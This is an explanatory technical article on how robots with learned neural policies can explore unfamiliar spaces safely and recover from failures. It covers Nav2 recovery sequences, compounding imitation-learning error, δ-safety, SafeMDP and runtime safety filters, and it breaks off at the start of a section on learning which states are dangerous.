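# Safe exploration and recovery for learned robot policies in unfamiliar settings

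## How robots traditionally recover, and what a neural policy changes

In robotics, safe exploration means acting in unfamiliar surroundings without doing irreversible damage. Recovery means returning to normal operation after a failure, such as losing track of position or dropping an object. Engineers have usually handled both with hand-written routines. When part of the robot's program fails, the robot stops, turns to look around or backs away, and then tries again.

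Many newer robots run on a learned policy. A policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into its next action. In a learned policy, that rule is stored in the weights of a neural network trained on demonstrations or by trial and error. Such networks can do things that nobody knows how to program by hand. But engineers designed the traditional recovery routines for hand-written programs, and it is not obvious which of them still work with a learned policy.

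Most robots in use do not yet face this problem. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) count around 5 million single-purpose industrial robots, which repeat one job such as spray-painting cars. They describe the more versatile AI robots as still glitchy, and calculate that even a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes a day if it made 10,000 movements. The harm from those mistakes depends largely on how many the robot can correct.

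A wheeled robot with an arm enters an unfamiliar storeroom to fetch a part from a shelf at the far end. Halfway down the aisle between the racks, a closed carton blocks its way, and the gap on either side is too narrow for the robot. From where it stands, the robot cannot tell with its cameras and laser whether the carton is empty or full of glass. It also cannot tell whether someone will come back for the carton in a minute or left it there a month ago.

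### The classical design

Nav2, a widely used set of free navigation programs for mobile robots, is a good example of the traditional design. It splits the work among components that an engineer can inspect one at a time. Sensors, often a laser scanner or a depth camera, measure distances. A localisation component estimates where the robot is by comparing the sensor readings with a map of the building, if one exists. Otherwise, a method called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) builds the map as the robot moves. The readings also feed a costmap, a flat grid whose cells are marked as unknown, free, occupied, or penalised because an obstacle is nearby. A planner searches the grid for a path to the goal. A controller turns the path into wheel speeds, using a smaller grid that moves with the robot.

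The grid can distinguish empty floor from floor that no sensor has covered, but the default settings in Nav2 blur the two. According to Nav2's *Costmap 2D* reference, unknown space counts as free unless an engineer turns on the option to track it. Nav2's NavFn planner can also plan paths through unknown space by default. These settings are useful because a robot barred from unseen cells could hardly cross a new room. Still, they mean that even when the grid can mark unknown space, the robot's caution towards it depends on configuration.

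In the storeroom, the laser marks the near face of the carton as occupied, and the floor behind the carton stays unobserved. The grid doesn't record weight or contents, so a carton and a concrete pillar look the same in it.

### The recovery sequence

Nav2 chooses a robot's actions with a behaviour tree, a branching list of tasks in which each parent node picks the next task according to whether the last one succeeded or failed. Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* divides the default tree into a navigation half and a recovery half. The navigation half recomputes the path once a second and drives along it. If the planner fails, it returns an error code, which the tree uses to check whether a recovery could help. If so, the tree clears the planner's map and tries once more. If the controller fails, the tree follows the same steps with the controller's smaller map. *From the Desks of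 ROS Maintainers*, a 2023 survey of the software, describes the same division between remedies for one component and a general branch for failures of the whole system.

The general branch holds four actions. The robot performs one, tries to navigate again, and moves on to the next if that fails. *The Marathon 2* (Macenski, Martín and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced Nav2, explains that designers conventionally order recoveries from conservative to aggressive, and it links each recovery to a type of problem.

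| Action | Default setting | Cause of failure it presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the obstacle maps | Both maps, entirely | Faulty readings have put obstacles in the map that do not exist |
| Turn in place | 1.57 radians, a quarter turn | The robot seems trapped, or has a poor view of the space around it |
| Wait | 5 seconds | The obstacle will leave by itself, as a person would |
| Back up | 0.30 metres at 0.15 metres per second | The robot has got into a bad spot and the space behind it is free |

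According to Nav2's *Behavior Server* reference, the software looks two seconds ahead for collisions during the two actions that move the robot, turning and reversing. The default retreat is 0.30 metres at 0.15 metres per second, which takes two seconds, so the check at the start covers all of it. However, the check can only detect obstacles that are in the robot's map, and if all the sensors face forward, the map may show little of what is behind the robot.

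In the storeroom, the planner finds no path past the carton. The robot clears its maps, but at the default rate of five updates a second, the laser puts the carton back almost at once. The robot turns a quarter circle and faces a rack. It waits five seconds, but the carton stays. It reverses 30 centimetres, which makes no more room in the corridor. The default limit of six retries lets it clear the maps and turn once more before the tree returns failure. The default tree does not alert anyone, though Nav2's guide suggests a message to an operator as a recovery that engineers may add. Nav2 also offers a mode in which a person steers while the software checks for collisions. The robot never uses its arm, because none of the four actions is designed for an obstacle that would slide aside if pushed.

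The sequence works well where its assumptions hold. Macenski and colleagues ran two robots through a university building among students for 22.8 hours and 37.4 miles. The robots carried out 168 recoveries and completed every navigation task without a collision or emergency stop. This version of the tree cleared the map, turned and waited, but did not back up. Most of the recoveries had one of two causes. In crowds, the planner could find no route, and clearing the map or waiting solved the problem. In long, repetitive corridors full of people, the robot's estimate of its position became unreliable, and turning in place helped restore it. The result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar places, because the team had mapped the building beforehand and capped the speed at 0.45 metres per second. On rare occasions, someone also had to ask students to step off the exact spot the robot was heading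 for.

Aguado, Gómez and colleagues (2023), in *Category Theory for Autonomous Robots*, object that only the engineers know the reasons for these recoveries. The robot has no representation of why waiting should help, so it cannot tell when waiting is pointless. A recovery can also disturb a component that was working. In their example, clearing the planner's map can also clear the map of a controller that had no fault.

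### Policies learned from data

Each step of the Nav2 sequence starts when a component returns failure. A learned policy has no failure output. It maps observations to actions, so any image in the right format produces an action, even if the training data contained nothing like it. It also does not keep a grid with cells marked unknown. Researchers can add a detector for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data by some stated measure, but the policy itself keeps issuing commands.

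There are two main ways to train a neural policy. In imitation learning, an expert, often a person steering the robot by remote control, supplies recordings of what the robot sensed and what the expert did. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the network to reproduce the expert's action for each observation. In reinforcement learning, the robot, or a simulation of it, tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training shifts the policy towards actions that led to a higher total. The reward might be one point for reaching the shelf and a large penalty for a collision. Imitation learning gives the network examples of success but few of trouble. Reinforcement learning can supply both, but only for the kinds of trouble that occurred in training.

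A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind VLA that controls an entire humanoid, which can walk to a table, pick up a watering can and place it on a shelf. A separate reasoning model plans the steps, tracks progress and can request human help when uncertain. This partly restores the classical division of labour, with a network replacing the hand-written tree. In November 2026 the company released a successor, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable VLA.

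A neural policy produces an action for every input, whereas a planner given an unreachable goal returns an error. In a simulated task described in *FocusVLA* (2026), the robot drops the object on the way, but the arm continues to the target and goes through the motion of setting it down. The paper attributes such behaviour to overfitting to the ideal course of the task. The same policy can recover from some errors, and in another run it misses the grasp, tries again and completes the task. The policy in *Leap-VLA* (2026) similarly failed to adapt when testers changed the instructions, typically reverting to the task it had trained on.

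Unfamiliar conditions cause far more failures in some models than in others. A common test, LIBERO-Plus, takes a set of simulated manipulation tasks and changes the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise or the layout of objects. *ΔWAM* (2026), which joins a policy to a world model (a network that predicts what the robot will sense after a given action), succeeds in 98.2% of attempts in the original setting and 87.8% across the changes. An average like this can hide a much lower success rate under one kind of change. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeds in 88.6% of attempts when testers rephrase the instruction, but only 9.8% when they move the camera. An engineer who put such a policy on the storeroom robot would need to know which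 kind of change the storeroom brings, and the policy's output does not indicate this.

### How small errors compound

A robot can end up in unfamiliar states because of its policy's own mistakes, as well as changes in its surroundings. Suppose a policy errs on one decision in a hundred in situations from the expert's demonstrations, and a task takes 100 decisions. If each mistake left later decisions unaffected, the policy would average one mistake per task.

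Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a simple example in which the true figure is far higher. A program predicts a sequence one item at a time. In training it always sees the correct previous item; in use it sees its own previous answer. With an error rate ε and a sequence of T steps, the expected number of mistakes is

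T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the formula gives about 29 expected errors. It applies to a sequence with two possible items, in which one wrong answer makes the next answer wrong too, until a second error happens to cancel the first. The expected number of errors is about 0.5 over 10 steps and about 475 over 1,000 steps, compared with 0.1 and 10 if mistakes were independent. Ross and colleagues show that, in general, behaviour cloning can add a cost of up to T²ε, while independent mistakes would add only Tε. This growth is called compounding error.

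Robots have a harder version of the problem, because their positions and commands vary continuously. If every step enlarged an existing deviation by 10%, a one-millimetre slip would grow to 2.6 millimetres after ten steps and about 12 centimetres after fifty. If every demonstration ran down the middle of a corridor, the camera on a robot that has drifted off that line shows the racks from an angle that none of the recordings contain, so the policy's next command is a guess.

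A learned policy's errors can grow rapidly even in a stable system, where disturbances die away by themselves. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that for some stable systems, any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from demonstrations makes errors in use that grow exponentially with the length of the task, relative to its error on the expert's data. Their proof uses two systems, each paired with its own expert, and the demonstrations are not enough to tell the pairs apart. Each expert stabilises its own system but not the other, so a policy that imitates well destabilises one of the two. A policy that sent no commands would be safe in both, but it would imitate the experts poorly.

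Current robots use several methods that the theorem does not rule out. In action chunking, the policy commits to a short run of actions before taking a new observation. A diffusion policy produces an action by removing noise from a random starting point in stages. In a simulation of a system designed to be difficult, Simchowitz and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy drifted less, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Even so, sending no command beat every learned policy in the long run. Demonstrations that cover a wide band around the expert's usual path also help, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both these demonstrations and chunking. If the system is unstable, no method that learns from expert recordings alone can rule out exponential error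 growth.

Ross and colleagues proposed a different solution, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The current policy runs, the expert gives the right action for each situation it reached, and the next policy trains on all the data so far. The data then includes the learner's own mistakes. The added cost falls to uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the policy itself leads to, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can grow with T and the advantage disappears, even with perfect supervision.

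### Exploring in training and acting after deployment

DAgger and reinforcement learning both deliberately let a policy make mistakes. The learner must try actions of uncertain value to improve, and researchers often use "safe exploration" to mean limiting the damage while it does so. Two of DAgger's tests used a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where driving off the track or losing a life only means restarting. With a real robot, a person can stand by to reset the scene.

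Unlike a robot in training, the robot in the storeroom usually has a frozen policy, meaning that its weights no longer change, so it learns nothing from a mistake. Nobody supplies the correct action or undoes the damage if it crushes a carton. If the robot nudges the carton, it does so to find out whether this particular carton will move, and it has to find out before it commits to pushing. A limit on the number of accidents in training does not carry over to a room that training left out, and a low failure rate in training does not show that the robot can recover from the failures that remain.

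### What the classical methods assume

Hand-written recovery and cautious testing of obstacles rest on six assumptions about the robot and its surroundings.

- There is a known home state, a good state to which the robot must be able to return, such as the open floor at the storeroom's entrance.
- The unknown is recognisable, so that the robot can tell an unfamiliar situation from a familiar one before it acts.
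- Motion is reversible. Driving 30 centimetres back undoes driving 30 centimetres forward.
- Contact is harmless and informative: a light push damages neither carton nor robot, and it shows whether the carton will slide.
- Standing still is safe, for the robot and for anyone near it.
- A person is within reach, and can help before the delay does harm.

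## Recoverability: when an exploratory action can be undone

A robot that enters an unfamiliar aisle can undo the move if it can drive out again. That may depend on information it does not yet have, such as whether a door locks behind it or whether its wheels can climb back up a ledge. Researchers have an exact definition of this kind of safety, and it applies to any policy, hand-written or learned. The methods for checking it are harder to apply to learned policies, because they require information about the robot's state and surroundings that a learned policy may not have.

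### Ergodicity and δ-safety

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities that each action leads to other states. An MDP is ergodic if, from every state, some policy eventually reaches every other state. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, informally describe an ergodic environment as one that eventually forgives any mistake.

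Most exploration methods with proofs of efficiency assume ergodicity. R-max, for example, adds a bonus to the reward for actions whose results are still uncertain, so the robot favours whatever it has tried least. In an ergodic world, the robot can recover from a bad choice and loses only time. But a robot helicopter that has crashed cannot take off again, so the proofs do not hold for it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees still essentially rely on trying every possible behaviour.

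Moldovan and Abbeel instead restrict the robot to policies that preserve a way home. Their condition involves two policies: an outbound policy that explores, and a return policy that takes over when someone recalls the robot. The outbound policy πₒ is δ-safe if there is a return policy πᵣ such that

E_β [ E_{s₀,πₒ} [ E_{S_T,πᵣ} [ B ] ] ] ≥ δ.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example in the storeroom |
|---|---|---|
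| s₀ | The home state | The open floor at the entrance |
| πₒ | The outbound policy | Driving down the aisle to look for the part |
| T | The recall time | The moment the battery runs low |
| S_T | The robot's state at the recall time | Halfway down the aisle |
| πᵣ | The return policy | Reversing out of the aisle |
| B | 1 if the robot ever reaches s₀ after the recall, otherwise 0 | 1 if it gets back to the entrance |
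| β | The robot's belief about the dynamics: a probability for each way its actions might work | A 90% chance that the wheels grip, 10% that they slip |
| E | An average over whatever the subscript names | |
| δ | The safety level, between 0 and 1 | 0.95 |

The innermost average is the probability of getting home from wherever the robot is when it is recalled. The middle average is taken over the places where the robot could be at that point, and the outermost over its beliefs about the dynamics. For convenience, Moldovan and Abbeel assume the recall comes with the same small probability, 1 − γ, at every step. With γ = 0.999, the robot explores for about 1,000 steps on average.

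Suppose a ledge crosses the aisle. The robot can roll down it, and its model gives it a 90% chance of climbing back up. If the robot is beyond the ledge half the time when it is recalled, its chance of getting home is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The policy is 0.95-safe, although the chance from the far side of the ledge is only 0.9. An engineer who cares about the worst moment of the trip therefore needs a stricter condition than this average. The formula also sets no time limit, so a return that takes a week counts as a success, though Moldovan and Abbeel mention a variant with a deadline.

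At a given moment of the trip, the robot is in a recoverable state if some available policy can bring it back to a known good state with a stated probability.

### Three simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel give a small counterexample to each of three easier approaches: marking certain states as unsafe and keeping the robot out of them, checking only that some way back exists, and planning with the average of all the dynamics the robot considers possible.

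Marking states fails because risk can build up over repeated visits. In the counterexample, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same recoverable state. One then moves back and forth and is safe at level 0.8. The other repeats an action that may drop the robot into a sink, a state with no way out, so the robot is certain to end up there eventually. If the risk were 10% per attempt, the robot would have a 35% chance of avoiding the sink over ten attempts and a 12% chance over twenty.

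A return route can also exist without the robot knowing which way to go. Suppose the robot knows that exactly one of two corridors leads home, considers them equally likely, and cannot turn round after entering one. It then has only a 50% chance of getting home. The definition therefore requires a single return policy that works well on average across all the robot's beliefs, rather than a different policy for each possible building. If the robot could see from the junction which corridor was open, the single policy of taking the open corridor would be enough.

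The error in averaging the dynamics is harder to spot. Suppose a door has closed behind the robot and is equally likely to be locked or merely shut. The robot doesn't know which, but the door's state is fixed, so the true chance of getting home is 50%. The averaged model instead treats the state as if it were redrawn at random on every push. Each push then opens the door with probability 0.5, regardless of earlier pushes, so ten pushes would succeed with 99.9% probability and the robot would be certain to get home eventually.

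### A condition that a robot can compute

Checking δ-safety exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by translating 3SAT, a logic puzzle, into the problem of whether a robot can get home. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three conditions on a shared set of true-or-false variables, and at least one condition in every clause must hold. In the robot's version, each clause is a row of three gates, and a gate opens only if its condition is true. The robot must pass through one gate in every row, and its model assigns equal probability to every combination of variable values. It has a chance of getting home if and only if some combination satisfies every clause, so checking for that chance requires solving the puzzle. With 30 variables, there are about a billion combinations.

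The puzzle is hard because one unknown fact can affect several places at once. A safe explorer usually needs such links between places to learn about one before going there.

Moldovan and Abbeel avoid the exact calculation by computing a lower bound on the probability of return. They use the averaged dynamics after all, but subtract a penalty for each action whose result is uncertain:

σ(s, a) = Σ_{s′} E_β [ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ].

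Here P is the unknown probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and p is the average of P over the robot's beliefs. If the robot knows the probabilities exactly, the penalty is zero. If an action either always works or never works, and the robot believes with probability q that it works, the penalty is −2q(1 − q).

For the door, q is 0.5 and the penalty is −0.5. Let v be the lower bound on the chance of getting home. Each push incurs the penalty, then takes the robot home with probability 0.5 or leaves it where it was, so v = −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × v, which gives v = 0. The plain average gives a chance of 1, and the true chance is 0.5. The bound is very cautious here, but it never overstates the robot's safety.

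The algorithm first finds the return policy with the highest bound from every state. Then it finds the outbound policy that gains the most from exploring, among those whose bound meets the required δ. Linear programming solves both problems efficiently. The robot takes one action, updates its beliefs with what it observes, and repeats the calculation.

Moldovan and Abbeel first tested this on grids whose squares have heights from 1 to 5. The simulated robot can drop any distance but climb only one level, and it sees the heights of adjacent squares. In one layout, moving east would strand the robot if an unseen square had one particular height out of the five, so the true chance of return is 0.8. The lower bound on this chance is 0.6, so the robot moves east only if the required δ is 0.6 or less. On randomly generated grids, the safety constraint increased the share of the map the robot uncovered,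 because unconstrained explorers kept getting stuck.

The second test used elevation data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could drive into craters it could not leave. The researchers tested how much 15,000 steps of exploration reduced the uncertainty in the rover's height map, measured as entropy.

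| Required safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Average planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 constraint to the averaged dynamics did equally badly, so the third counterexample matters in practice. Lowering δ helped the rover learn more, but at 0.70 the constraint allows up to a 30% chance that the rover will be unable to return. The method also had the advantage of satellite measurements, accurate to about a quarter of a metre, which gave it a belief about the height of every square before the rover moved.

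### Inevitable collision states

For a fast vehicle, the main question is often whether it can still avoid a crash. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines an inevitable collision state as one from which the robot will eventually hit an obstacle whatever it does. LaValle's textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. Neither braking nor steering can prevent the crash.

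Fraichard (2007) works out in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* that a robot moving at speed v with a maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If the storeroom robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 0.5 metres to stop from 1 metre per second and 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. At 0.45 metres per second, the limit Macenski and colleagues set for their robots, it would need 10 centimetres. If a trolley is coming towards the robot at speed w, the distance increases to (v + w)²/2a, because the robot has to stop and then reverse as fast as the trolley is approaching. If both move at 1 metre per second, the robot must start braking when the trolley is 2 metres away.

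A robot that avoids states where a collision is inevitable may still be unable to return to where it started. LaValle describes a car that cannot reverse out of a dead-end alley. The car can stop, so a collision is not inevitable, but the car is trapped. In Moldovan and Abbeel's terms, it has no return policy. Whether standing still is safe depends on the robot and on who is nearby.

Working out which states make a collision inevitable is also difficult. According to Fraichard, a robot must account for its own dynamics, predict how other objects will move, and in general look infinitely far ahead. Several museum-guide robots and a robotic wheelchair used collision avoidance that failed at least one of these requirements, yet they had operated in crowds without noticeable collisions. Fraichard conjectures that this was only because people got out of their way. *Safe Motion using Viability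 Kernels* describes most approximations as either too conservative or unable to provide a proper guarantee. Even an exact calculation would cover only the obstacles the robot knows about.

### How SafeMDP enlarges a safe set

Moldovan and Abbeel's linear programs are slow to solve even for small maps. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, propose SafeMDP, an algorithm that needs less computation and treats danger and movement separately. The robot knows exactly where each action will take it, but it doesn't know each state's safety value (for example, how gentle the slope is), which must stay above a threshold h.

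The robot estimates these values with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function. For every state, the model gives an estimate and a margin of error. Each measurement shrinks the margin for the measured state and for states the model treats as similar. The robot starts with a small set of states known to be safe and then repeats the following steps.

1. It looks for new states that must be safe because they are close to one that already is. If the safety value can change by at most L per unit of distance, a state at distance d from a safe state with lower bound l is safe when l − Ld ≥ h.
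2. It keeps only the new states that it can reach in one move from the previous safe set, and from which it can return to that set without leaving safe ground.
3. Within the resulting set, it picks out states where a favourable measurement would prove further states safe.
4. It chooses the most uncertain of these, drives there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates the model.

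The robot stops when no such measurement would teach it enough to be worthwhile. Suppose a square's safety value is at least 3 units above the threshold, and safety values can fall by at most 2 units per metre. Every square within 1.5 metres must then be safe, and the robot can establish this without visiting them.

The first step shows why the method needs both a safe starting set and hazards that vary smoothly. Without a known safe state, the robot has nothing to compare neighbouring states with, so it can't tell whether its first move is safe. If the floor can drop away suddenly, L has no finite value, and measurements on one side of the edge can't be used to predict the hazard on the other. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration hopeless without a safe starting location, and impossible without any prior knowledge of how the hazard behaves.

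When its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees, with a probability chosen in advance, that the robot never enters an unsafe state and that after a finite number of measurements it has found everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. In a simulation on a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without entering the crater. A version that ignored the need to return got stuck early on, and one that ignored slopes eventually attempted an unsafe move. However, Turchetta and colleagues used narrower margins of error than the theorem requires, because the full margins make the robot very cautious. They also had to tune the model to get both safety and useful exploration.

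*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to actions with random results. In 80 simulated trials, the robot made its intended move only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally. The new method reached the goal every time without entering an unsafe state, while an earlier method that ignored the randomness entered one in 65% of trials. In another test, a simulated arm had to push past bottles of unknown weight without tipping any of them too far. With the more cautious of two settings, the arm reached its goal in 76% of 55 trials and never exceeded the tipping limit. The comparison method reached the goal in 36% and exceeded the limit in 51%.

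This version still assumes a safe start, a smoothly varying hazard, full knowledge of the current state, and known probabilities for each action's results. When several objects can move, it also no longer guarantees a way back, because a moved object may make the return path unsafe.

### A policy that sees only images

If a frozen VLA drives the storeroom robot from camera images alone, the assumption of a safe start is much easier to satisfy than the others, because a person can put the robot down on open floor at the entrance.

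All of these methods depend on identifying the robot's state, or at least whether that state is safe. A camera image leaves out relevant facts, such as what the carton holds, and compressing the image can discard more. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that an encoder, the part of a network that compresses images, can give a safe state and an unsafe state the same code, so any check that uses only this code must treat them alike. The experiments in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) show that controllers that rely on such a code can act unsafely when it lacks the features that determine safety. The robot may even have trouble recognising its home state if two aisles look the same. In theory, the belief β can include the hidden facts, but someone then has to supply their probabilities.

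The frozen policy does not supply these probabilities. The Mars rover had elevation data, whereas a VLA trained on demonstrations has learned which actions people tend to take, not how likely a carton is to slide or a door to lock. A world model comes closer because it predicts the results of actions. But randomly sampling whether the door opens on each imagined push repeats the mistake of averaging the dynamics. The door has to stay either locked or unlocked throughout an imagined trip. Even then, the probabilities come from the training data, which is least reliable in an unfamiliar room.

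Many of the hazards a robot arm meets also change abruptly. A cup is stable up to the edge of the table, and a pane of glass holds until it breaks. Shinde and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem because their bottles did not tip until the arm touched them. To make the danger rise gradually, they added a penalty for being close to a bottle. They could do this because they already knew which objects mattered and where those objects were. In their hardware trials, an arm pushed crisp cans of various weights, and a depth camera provided this information by tracking printed markers.

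Distances between images cannot replace distances between states. A small turn of the camera changes almost every pixel without changing the danger, while a thin, dangerous gap in the floor may change only a few pixels. A bound on how fast the danger can change with image distance would therefore be either wrong or too loose to prove any new state safe.

### The case for keeping the definition

Even if nobody can compute δ for a robot like this, the definition can still be useful, because it requires much less than the algorithms do. It needs an outbound policy, a return policy, a home state and a rule for when the recall comes. An engineer can run the VLA in a test room, interrupt it at random moments, switch to the return policy and count how often the robot gets home. This requires no Gaussian process, no smoothness assumption and no access to the network's weights. If all of 59 independent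 trials succeed, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true return rate is above 95%. Showing a rate above 99% with the same confidence takes 299 trials without a failure.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar count for simulated robots learning to walk. A fixed recovery policy took over whenever a robot strayed too far from its upright stance. On a four-legged robot called Ant, 8.7% of these interventions ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on another simulated robot, HalfCheetah. This figure is not exactly 1 − δ, because the count starts when the recovery policy takes over and not at a random recall time. Still, it shows that a return rate can be measured without a belief about the dynamics, and that it can differ greatly between robots. Even the less reliable recovery policy was useful, since Ant fell 43 times less often in training than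 with a standard learning method.

A high return rate in one building, like a low failure rate in training, is weak evidence of how a robot will do in another building with ledges and self-locking doors. Daneshmand and colleagues don't promise perfect safety, and say that nobody can guarantee it during training without prior knowledge of the dynamics. Plaut and colleagues prove a guarantee for worlds with irreversible mistakes, but they replace that knowledge with a mentor whom the learner can ask for help. Their learner also has to transfer what it learns between similar states, so it still needs a notion of similarity.

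The definition also helps to distinguish claims that sound alike. *RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, counts a state as recoverable if other policies could complete the task from there. This is reasonable for a benchmark, since it rules out impossible tests. But a robot alone in a storeroom faces the corridor problem again, because it can't use a route that only some other policy can find. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) gives each driving state a recoverability score from 0 to 1 and edits the policy to raise the score. This is closer to what the storeroom robot needs, although the score again depends on knowing the state.

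The engineer has to decide what counts as home, the state to which the robot must be able to return. If home is defined only by the robot's location, a robot that crushes a carton of glass and drives back to the entrance counts as recovered. Including the carton's state in the definition prevents this, because the robot cannot undo the breakage. But home would then also be unreachable after the robot pushed a carton five centimetres aside and could not put it back, unless the engineer accepts a range of arrangements.

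## Safety filters learned from data

A safety filter is meant to prevent unrecoverable failures while the robot is running, whereas counting how often a robot gets home only measures how recoverable its mistakes are. The filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that could lead to an unrecoverable failure. An engineer can put a filter around a VLA without retraining the VLA or knowing how it works inside.

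### An untrusted controller with a trusted backup

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a general design in which a monitor watches the state of the system and the commands of a primary controller, and a backup controller takes over when a command would be unsafe. The paper introduces the design with a case from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller can be a pilot, a hand-written program or a neural network. The safety argument does not depend on it, so an engineer can swap in a larger network without repeating the verification.

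The filter must keep the system in states from which it can continue to avoid failure. The monitor must check more than whether the system is currently breaking a rule, because a crash can become inevitable before it happens.

The Simplex architecture is a classic version of this design. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to twenty years earlier. It has an unverified advanced controller, a simpler baseline controller and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers certify the last two in advance. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as a set within which the baseline controller can keep the system forever. A common switching rule shrinks this set by the furthest the system could move in one time step, and switches to the baseline controller when the system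 leaves the smaller set. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes how the decision module can also return control to the advanced controller once the system is safe and stable.

Suppose the storeroom robot's backup is to brake, and the robot needs half a metre to stop from its top speed of 1 metre per second. If the decision module runs ten times a second, the robot can travel another 10 centimetres before the next check, so the backup must take over while the robot is still at least 60 centimetres from the carton. "Recoverable" is weaker here than in the definition of δ-safety, because it does not require that the robot can return home.

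Braking on a flat floor is an easy backup to verify, but it is much harder to find a verified backup for an arm that is halfway through lifting an open bag. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces the advance proof about the backup with checks at run time. In one case study, neural networks provably prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands. People must still specify what counts as a collision and how an F-16 moves.

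### Reachability and barrier functions

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for computing which states are already lost. In the form given by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, it assigns each state s a value

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }.

Here ℓ(s) is the current safety margin, such as the distance to the carton, and is negative once the robot has failed. The function f(s, a) gives the next state after action a. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable from state s. When the failure is a collision, such states are called inevitable collision states.

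Suppose the robot is 3 metres from the carton, moving at 2 metres per second, and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. After one second it is 1.5 metres away, and after two seconds it has stopped at 1 metre. Working backwards, V is 1 in the final state, min(1.5, 1) = 1 a second earlier, and min(3, 1) = 1 at the start. In general, for a robot approaching at speed v from distance d with maximum deceleration b, V = d − v²/(2b). If the robot had started 1 metre away, V would have been 1 − 2 = −1, and no action could have prevented the collision.

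The simplest reachability filter ignores the policy's actions until V is about to reach zero, and then takes the safest action available. A control barrier function intervenes more gradually. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a function h that is zero or positive in safe states, and require every action to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but the smaller it is, the more slowly it may do so, and at zero it may not shrink at all. The filter makes the smallest change to the proposed action that meets this condition. With a single condition of this kind, a short formula gives the answer.

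The braking robot can use d − v²/2b as its barrier function. The table compares the two filters when the robot is moving at 1 metre per second and α is 1 per second.

| Distance to the carton | Margin h, equal to V | Reachability filter | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m | Allows any action | Allows acceleration up to 0.5 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | Allows any action | Allows the robot to hold its speed |
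| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | Allows any action | Requires braking at 0.5 m/s² or more |
| 0.5 m | 0 m | Requires full braking | Requires full braking |

Both methods need a formula for the margin and a model of the motion. The usual way to compute V exactly is to fill in a grid of states, which works only when a few numbers describe the state. With 100 grid points per dimension, three dimensions need a million points and six need a trillion. For many hazards, nobody can write a simple formula for the margin, such as how close an open bag is to spilling or a carton of glass is to breaking.

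### Learning which states are dangerous

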